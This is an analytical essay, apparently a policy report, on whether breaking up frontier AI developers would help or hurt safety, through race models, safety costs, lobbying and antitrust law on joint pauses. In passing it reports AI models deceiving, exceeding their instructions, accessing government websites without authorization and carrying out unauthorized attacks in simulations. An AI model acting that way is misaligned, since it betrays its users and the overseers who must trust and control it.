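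But a breakup would reduce the power of a single company whose mistakes affect hundreds of millions of users and whose lobbyists can influence the rules it must follow. Two companies might try different safety methods, so a flaw in one method would not affect both. A unit separated from a large parent would no longer face the parent's demands for products.

### The race model

Most of the theoretical work concerns the extra rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise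 causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start at the same safety level, *s*, and one considers lowering its level by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, and each extra win is worth *s*, so it would gain 0.01 × *s*. But the team already wins half the time, and a disaster would become one percentage point more likely in those cases, so it would also lose 0.005. The gain equals the loss when *s* is 0.5, so both teams settle at that level and the chance of disaster is 50%.

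With three teams, each wins only a third of the time, so the expected loss from the same cut falls to about 0.0033. The teams settle at a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. The general formula is *s* = *µ*/(*en*) for *n* teams, up to a maximum of 1. In this model, an extra rival reduces the expected loss from cutting corners without increasing the reward, because a team's own carelessness matters only if it wins.

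The result also depends on what the teams know. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second team, so its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. These two cases happen to give the same risk when *µ* and *e* are both 1:

| Teams | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if teams know their own or everyone's |
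|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 6 | 83% | 86% |

These percentages suggest that an extra rival matters less in a crowded field. Going from two teams to three adds up to 17 percentage points, while going from five to six adds about three. The second change might happen if a court split one of today's five leading American developers. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *µ* for AI.

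Adding teams can even reduce the risk if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.9%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to change the number of AI teams is usually to encourage them to merge. Splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would have to forget each other's capabilities. Companies created by a breakup could hardly do that, since they would start with the same model weights and their employees would be former colleagues.

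In the version with public capabilities, dividing the leader into two companies that both stayed ahead of everyone else would reduce their safety level to zero, because neither would have a lead over the other. Dividing the second-ranked company might instead increase safety if it fell further behind and gave the leader more room for caution.

The model leaves out regulators, customers who punish unsafe products, and teams' ability to respond to one another over time. It also assumes that finishing first is decisive. It is more useful for explaining why a company that cares about safety might still take risks than for estimating how large those risks would be.

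Shared ownership could reduce those risks by lowering enmity. In the case with three uninformed teams, halving *e* cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 33%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses a similar model to argue that companies would be more careful if the winner had to donate much of an extremely large profit to good causes, because losing would then be less bad for them. Distributing shares pro rata, as the courts did with Standard Oil, would give both successor companies the same owners, which might also reduce enmity. This overlap weakened competition in gasoline but could make AI safer, though only if executives and founders cared about the shareholders' combined interests.

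### How later models change the picture

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to describing a breakup because it holds the industry's total resources fixed. In its model, companies divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the AI it builds is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

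They also find a critical number of companies above which companies keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. When there are few companies, giving each one more resources can improve safety. Splitting a company evenly would instead leave each new company with half the resources and add a competitor.

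*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race, covering the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer ruins them all.

| Situation | Compute spent on making models more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
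|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three competing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the value of arriving early so that three developers would spend half their compute on research, and the other rows follow from those choices. New developers in this model bring their own compute, whereas a breakup would divide existing compute. In a version where each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, individual developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in every case tested.

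The race also slows if arriving first matters less. Halving the effect of a head start in the three-developer case lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than removing a developer would achieve. An antitrust order could plausibly reduce the advantage of a head start without breaking up any developer, for example by banning exclusive contracts so that customers could more easily switch to a better model released later.

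*Racing to the Precipice* treats ignorance of capabilities as protective, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities can make a race worse. It models two companies that can change speed at any time. If the risk of disaster is low, both race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer a stable outcome, and each company may hold back as long as the other does. This restraint is harder to sustain if a company can conceal its progress until release, because it can build a lead before its rival responds.

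The two papers reach different conclusions because the teams in the earlier model choose only once, so they cannot use what they know about one another to enforce restraint. AI developers release models every few months and watch one another closely, which fits the newer model better. Successor companies would know each other's capabilities on the first day, but that knowledge would soon go out of date.

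*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about two-player races, finding that a shared danger does not by itself slow them. It takes the rate at which players learn about safety as given, so it cannot show how a breakup would change how much they spend on safety.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also tested this with human participants, who were paired and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Players who fell behind made more unsafe choices. This matters for an even split because it could leave each successor company about five months behind the frontier. But the players did not answer to a board or face lawsuits, so the experiment is better evidence that falling behind tempts people to be less safe than that a company would act on the temptation.

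### The fixed costs of safety work

Only some safety costs rise with the number of models a company releases. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends $300 million a year on secure test facilities, monitoring software and research into new dangers, however many models it has. It also releases four models a year and spends $50 million testing each one.

| Arrangement | Fixed costs | Testing | Total |
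|---|---|---|---|
| One company, four models | $300 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| Two companies, two models each | $600 million | $200 million | $800 million |
| Two companies, four models each | $600 million | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Two companies, two models each, sharing fixed costs | $300 million | $200 million | $500 million |

If the original company had $10 billion in revenue and spent 5% of it on safety, a successor with half the revenue and two models would have to spend 8%. At 5%, the successor would have $250 million for safety, which would not cover the fixed costs. It would probably cut research into new dangers before it cut testing, because it could not responsibly release an untested product.

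Some of the extra spending would be useful, because two teams may notice different things. Suppose one large team has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw and two smaller teams each have a 45% chance. If their chances are independent, at least one of the smaller teams will find it about 70% of the time. But this helps both companies only if the team that finds the flaw tells the other, which the telephone companies failed to do in 1991. Teams that had trained together would also tend to miss the same flaws at first.

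Duplicated costs and any price war between the two companies would make delays harder to absorb, because a company with thin profits has more to fear from a quarter without a new product. An even split would not automatically cause this problem, since each company would have half the bills as well as half the cash.

### Power over regulators

Companies can also influence how much safety work the law requires. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of publicly supporting safety while paying lobbyists to oppose it. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI says it is developing safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

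A smaller OpenAI would have less money for lobbying. But two successor companies might both oppose the same audits, and they could lobby against them together through a trade association. More competition could give them more reason to oppose audits. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought that racing directly increases lobbying for deregulation. A breakup would therefore make regulators harder to capture mainly if the successors wanted different rules. For example, a successor that sold to hospitals might welcome audits that its rival opposed.

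A company could also become careless if it were so large that it expected the government to protect it from failure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that protected companies may take excessive risks but describes the evidence as mixed.

### Evidence from the developers

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful test. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

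OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 had a commercial cost. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it came a day before the company's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI held the model back anyway, which is evidence against the simple claim that competition always overrides caution.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that size makes a company careful. OpenAI had other products to sell, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A successor company with a single aging model might have found the delay harder to accept. But OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. It had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization,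 and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A smaller company under the same scrutiny might also have cancelled its model.

The delay did not remove the danger from the market either, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. This is good evidence that competition affects OpenAI's policy, and a breakup would add another company whose releases could prompt such an adjustment. But it does not show that OpenAI has ever lowered a requirement for this reason.

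Former staff have described pressure from investors too. That same month, 12 former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's case arguing that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut even more corners on safety. They filed it before California and Delaware obtained their safety terms. They were worried about the pursuit of profit, and a court that divided the company could leave that unchanged or even strengthen it.

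There is little evidence comparing larger and smaller developers. Jackson thinks the trailing companies, which he lists as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, have huge incentives to push past safety concerns. Google and Meta are much larger businesses than OpenAI, so if he is right, a company's place in the race matters more than its size. But this is a journalist's argument about incentives, without measurements of what the companies do. The *International AI Safety Report* said in 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. Even a good study would have trouble isolating the effect of size, because the few leading developers also differ in their owners, products and founders.

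### How a separate DeepMind would earn its money

The arguments about size and commercial pressure both apply to DeepMind. *Should we break up Google DeepMind?* (Hillebrandt 2024), an April post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that regulators should review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind and its 2023 merger with Google Brain, and consider undoing them. Its reasons were mostly about market power, taxes, privacy and the public interest, but commenters soon turned to AI risk.

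One commenter thought that separating DeepMind from Google would give it more autonomy and less money for computing, both of which could slow it down. Another expected the opposite, because a breakup would increase competition and make it harder to agree on a slowdown. A third predicted that Google would rebuild its own laboratory, leaving two companies racing instead of one. Someone else replied that DeepMind would find it easier to cooperate with OpenAI than Google would with Microsoft.

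A breakup might make AI developers less careful by changing how they are funded. A research institute that had to find customers to survive might be more inclined to race than one that had plenty of ad revenue and could support itself by making small improvements to search and advertising. Monopolies can also be slow to turn their research into products, as Google was with language models.

Hillebrandt's own account supports this concern. DeepMind had few sources of revenue apart from what Google paid it for internal services, and Google had waived $1.5 billion of DeepMind's debts. An independent DeepMind would have lost that support unless a court replaced it.

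Google's advertising money probably offers less protection now than it did in 2024. Google's main products now use Gemini, and chatbots may threaten search itself, so Google has a strong reason to push DeepMind for better models. Separation would replace this pressure with another kind, which would depend on the new company's income:

- **Selling models to the public** would put DeepMind in direct competition with OpenAI and Anthropic, with large computing bills and no parent to cover a bad year.
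- **A long contract with Google** would provide steady income, but Google could press for faster releases much as it does as the owner. The pressure would be weaker if the contract paid a fixed annual fee and did not penalize DeepMind for delaying a model.
- **Public or charitable funding** would remove most of the commercial pressure, though few donors could pay for frontier computing. The *AGI Race* paper finds that a cautious government-backed developer could improve safety in some circumstances.

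A court could influence this choice through the terms of the separation. If it simply distributed DeepMind's shares and let Google keep training Gemini, DeepMind would probably have to start selling models quickly.

### How the answer changes with the type of breakup

| Change | Developers in the race | Safety costs | Probable effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors sell their stakes | Same number | Little change | Small |
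| Cloud companies leave the model market | Depends on who keeps developing models | New costs for separated developers | Uncertain |
| DeepMind leaves Google | One more if Google keeps training Gemini | Partly duplicated | Depends on DeepMind's income |
| One developer becomes two rivals | One more | Mostly duplicated | Probably negative |

Making investors sell their shares would leave each developer's staff, models and safety program in place. It might reduce an investor's influence over release dates, but the supply contracts would remain. It would also slightly increase enmity between developers, because Google, as an investor in Anthropic, currently gains something when Anthropic succeeds.

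Separating layers of the industry would raise a different problem. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells model access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Competition leads those businesses to spend more on preventing errors than would maximize the industry's profits, because a firm with fewer costly accidents can take customers from its rivals. But the provider may spend too little on safety, because the businesses keep part of the benefit of a safer model.

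If a court made OpenAI give up ChatGPT, OpenAI could end up like the provider in Tsoy's model, with another company receiving the complaints when a chatbot gave bad advice. In the model, a minimum safety standard would increase spending, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, for which customers' complaints would come too late.

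Splitting one developer into two rivals is the hardest kind of breakup to justify on safety grounds. It would add a competitor, duplicate fixed costs and leave both companies behind their rivals, while the benefits of two independent safety teams would take time to appear. It would also weaken voluntary restraint. In Gan's three-developer race, if one developer nearly stops its research, the others reduce theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a court split the cautious company and only one half stayed cautious, its restraint would cover even less of the industry.

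A regulator with the power to block unsafe models could make the extra competitor created by a breakup much less dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns against relying on the free market for safety, because when one company cuts its testing to release sooner, the others face pressure to do the same. Without such a regulator, a court that created another developer would be relying mainly on that company's willingness to delay a release for safety testing.

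## Keeping safety work going after a separation

A judge who split an AI developer in two could use the decree to impose safety duties on both new companies, at least until the decree expired. The companies could also cooperate on safety voluntarily, but antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to hold back a product much more strictly than a single company's decision to hold one back.

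### Security clauses in earlier decrees

The 2002 judgment against Microsoft required it to share technical details of Windows with competitors, with exceptions for security. Microsoft could withhold details that would compromise particular encryption, antivirus or anti-piracy systems, such as the keys that unlock them. It could also refuse to license security-related protocols to a company that had a history of software piracy or no reasonable business need for them.

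Under this exception, Microsoft made the initial decision about what was too dangerous to disclose. Critics feared it would hide interfaces that competitors needed. An AI developer could abuse a similar clause more easily, because almost any training code or test result might help an attacker, and few outsiders could prove otherwise.

The Google search judgment leaves that decision to the technical committee and the plaintiffs, so Google can't shut out a rival just by calling it careless. But this process can be slow. The plaintiffs expected competitors to wait about a year for the data, and a new AI company that had to wait that long for its model weights might not survive.

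Both clauses limit what a company must share, but neither requires safety work. The AT&T decree's emergency-coordination clause came closer, but it did not commit any money.

A judge could go further if the case settles, because the two sides can agree to much more than a court could order after a trial. Without a settlement, the remedy has to address the antitrust violation, and the company could argue on appeal that a safety budget does nothing to restore competition. The plaintiffs could reply that the requirement prevents harm from the breakup itself, much as the Supreme Court gave Standard Oil more time to protect the oil supply. This reply is stronger for a temporary duty during the transfer than for a ten-year budget.

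### Terms for an AI developer

When a company spins off a division, it often keeps running the division's payroll and computer systems for a year or two. A court could order a similar arrangement for safety work, with the original testing and monitoring team serving both AI companies for perhaps 18 months. But the team would see both companies' unreleased models, and neither company would rush to build its own team. The decree could reduce that delay by transferring one job at a time to the companies' own teams, starting with monitoring.

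Long-term research would need a more durable arrangement, such as an institute that both companies fund, as the regional telephone companies funded Bellcore. Suppose the institute costs $300 million a year and the successors have annual revenue of $6 billion and $4 billion. A 3% levy on revenue would cover the cost, raising $180 million from the larger company and $120 million from the smaller. If the smaller company's revenue then fell by half, the institute would lose $60 million a year, so the decree would also need to set a minimum payment.

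The telephone companies sold Bellcore once they expected to compete with one another. Two AI companies might compete from the first day, so they would have little reason to keep their institute after the decree expired. The institute might last longer if other developers could join.

The industry already has a looser version of a court-ordered safety institute in the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Forum's fund for independent safety research and its voluntary information-sharing agreement, though the public knows very little about the agreement. A court-ordered institute could publish more, but its owners could still ignore its findings unless the decree let the institute delay a release.

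A minimum safety budget is easy to write but also easy to evade. A company required to spend 5% of its revenue on safety could count its spam filters toward the total. Compute use is harder to disguise because data centers keep records of what their chips run. If each successor had to devote 10% of its research compute to safety, a company that spent as much on research compute as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026 would owe $970 million worth for those six months. Training a model to follow instructions is often both safety work and product development, so someone would still have to decide how to count it.

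Outside testers could catch some of what a small safety team missed. The decree could require both companies to let groups such as METR examine models before release, on terms like those OpenAI accepted in November. But testers who found a dangerous flaw might have no power to stop the release, and the companies could end the arrangement when the decree expired.

The most urgent clause would cover the transfer. For every model in use, the decree should name one company that must respond to incidents at any hour and can shut the model off, even inside the other company's products. Otherwise each company might leave an urgent repair to the other, as happened before the Hatfield derailment. The named company should also pass an emergency drill before it takes over. The weakness of this plan is that a court can't make the few people who understand the monitoring software stay in their jobs.

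### How a breakup changes the legal position

An executive can tell two teams in the same company to share their test results or hold back a model. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because they share a single interest. After a breakup, the two teams would work for competitors, and Section 1 would cover an agreement between those companies' executives to do the same things.

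The clauses that stop a divided company from recombining could make cooperation even harder. The 1911 decree barred Standard Oil's successors from agreeing on quantities, and a joint decision to release no models for three months looks much like such an agreement. If one successor privately warned the other about a flaw in both companies' models, it could also violate a ban like Judge Jackson's on exclusive technical exchanges between the two Microsoft companies. A decree for an AI developer would therefore need an explicit exception for security warnings.

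### Research, standards and information sharing

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", including price-fixing and agreements to limit output.

Most safety cooperation should fall under the rule of reason. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists several useful forms, including testing one another's models, reporting incidents and near misses, pooling compute and setting technical standards. The legal risk grows if developers also discuss prices or launch dates.

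The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, gives joint research extra protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. If the companies notify the government of their venture, a plaintiff who wins can collect only actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. A jointly funded safety institute would probably qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output.

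OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may explain this limit. The desire to protect trade secrets is at least as plausible an explanation.

### Why an agreement to delay releases is riskier

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) considers a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Everyone would resume once the danger was under control.

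The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit. If each decides alone whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge. If they sign a contract with one another, a court could treat it as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se. They could instead each hire the same auditor to run the tests and decide when to pause work. Felstead finds this version easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

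The terms that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Developers would want written triggers, inspections and penalties for cheating, because without them each would suspect the others of continuing in secret.

Safety may not be an adequate defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work could endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers could reply that a failed model might harm millions of people who never bought it. A court might accept that, but a company's lawyers would take a large risk by relying on it.

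Felstead proposes several ways to reduce the uncertainty. They differ greatly in how well they would protect a joint delay:

| Proposal | Who would act | Protection for a joint delay |
|---|---|---|
| New guidelines on cooperation between competitors | Justice Department and FTC | Weak, since states and private plaintiffs could still sue |
| A review of one specific plan | Justice Department | Weak, for the same reason |
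| Let the 1984 act cover time-limited safety delays | Congress | Moderate: the rule of reason and lower damages |
| An antitrust exemption | Congress | Strong, if the companies meet its conditions |
| A legal duty to stop at set danger levels | Congress | Strongest, since no agreement is necessary |

In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors as outdated. They have since opened an inquiry into writing new ones.

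### The 2026 dispute over pacing

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on "pacing" AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability arrives. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has settled how pacing would work. This also makes it hard to write an exemption for it.

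Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay on September 12. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access to its systems. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar commitments.

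Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman saw no need to wait for one. Law360 reported in October that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson had already doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible if the exemption would last only until regulation arrives. Ferguson's suspicion makes more sense if the companies would prefer a private agreement they control.

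The White House chose a voluntary accord instead. On September 29 the leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, promised to strengthen their internal controls and hire outside auditors, with an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Each company can hire an auditor without agreeing with its rivals to delay anything, so the accord raises fewer antitrust problems than a joint pause would.

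### The exemption bill

Congress had been working on an exemption before Amodei's essay. Representative Bob Latta drafted one in June (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). On July 13, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed a similar amendment to the annual defense bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the bill.

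Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill on July 23, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It covers dangers such as theft by foreign adversaries, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Companies could share information about these dangers, or agree to delay a model's development or release, as long as safety was essentially their only purpose. They would have to prove that purpose if sued.

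The Senate amendment had protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. The separate bill goes further by explicitly protecting the agreement itself.

The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before starting a joint delay, but they would not need its approval. The bill sets no time limit on a delay and keeps the notice from the public. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger, for example by letting a foreign developer take the lead.

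The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) says that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing and dividing up markets, but that clause applies only to information sharing. The main safeguard for a joint delay is the requirement that safety be essentially its only purpose, and a judge might not examine that until years later.

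The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Companies were still asking for an exemption in October, which suggests the bill had not gone much further. It will expire with this Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it, alone or as part of another bill.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the executives' public exchange on September 12 was an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or even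 an exemption.

The plaintiffs' hardest task will be to prove an agreement. Executives can endorse an essay without promising one another anything, and two of the four announced no commitments. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25, but its agents had just accessed government websites without authorization, so it had its own reason to pause. The plaintiffs would also have to show what a better chatbot would have been worth to them.

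The suit is less than three months old and probably still at an early stage, with no reported ruling on its central claim. Even if it fails, it will give company lawyers a reason to discourage the next public conversation about slowing down.

### Arguments over an exemption

Supporters of the Senate bill think legal uncertainty keeps companies from sharing what they know. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that the bill would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said in the senators' announcement that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a good argument for protecting warnings about stolen weights or dangerous flaws, because such warnings benefit the public and do little harm to competition.

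The main objection is that a slowdown could benefit the companies that agree to it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A company five months ahead can sell the best model for a year without losing its lead if everyone stops for that year. The leader may still be sincere, but its motives are a poor basis for an exemption that rivals and customers would have to trust.

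Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulation, arguing that the developers had shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors and does not name them, so their answers are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

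Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and warnings, which are likely to be lawful already. It would help much less with a joint delay, because the subscribers could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved the plan. A regulator with the power to block a dangerous model would solve this problem, since a company that obeys the regulator has not conspired with anyone.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three proposals in Congress would create such a power. One, from Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Schiff's party will control both chambers from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but President Trump could veto a bill. Parekh reports that Amodei now also wants a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

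Without such a law, a judge who divided a developer could include a small version of it in the decree. If the technical committee found a dangerous flaw in both successors' models, the decree could require both to hold back new releases for up to 30 days unless the judge ended the delay sooner. The companies would be obeying the court, so they would not need to agree with each other. But the decree would bind only those two companies, so their rivals could keep releasing models.
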